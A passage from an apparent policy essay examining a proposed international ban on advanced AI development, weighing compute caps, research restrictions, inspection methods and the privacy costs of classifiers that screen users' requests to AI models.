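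The argument is sound for a cap near the frontier, where the relevant owners are a few large companies. It is weaker for MIRI's limit of 16 H100s, which would also cover many universities and smaller firms, and weaker still if algorithmic progress lowers the threshold towards ordinary computers.

Restrictions on research would affect people directly. Search warrants, monitored laptops and lie detector tests are much more invasive than registering a chip. In the United States, advance review of scientific papers would also face challenges under the constitutional protection of free speech. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might have to approve searches.

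Research restrictions could also reduce the privacy of ordinary users. Inspectors can use link limits and memory wipes to enforce a ban on training without reading anyone's conversations. But if users may not ask a model to help with forbidden AI research, somebody has to check what they ask. Scher proposes automated classifiers that examine users' requests and the model's answers. Many AI companies already use similar classifiers to look for other prohibited uses. It would be harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the classifiers covered every conversation, including those of hospitals, law firms and government offices.
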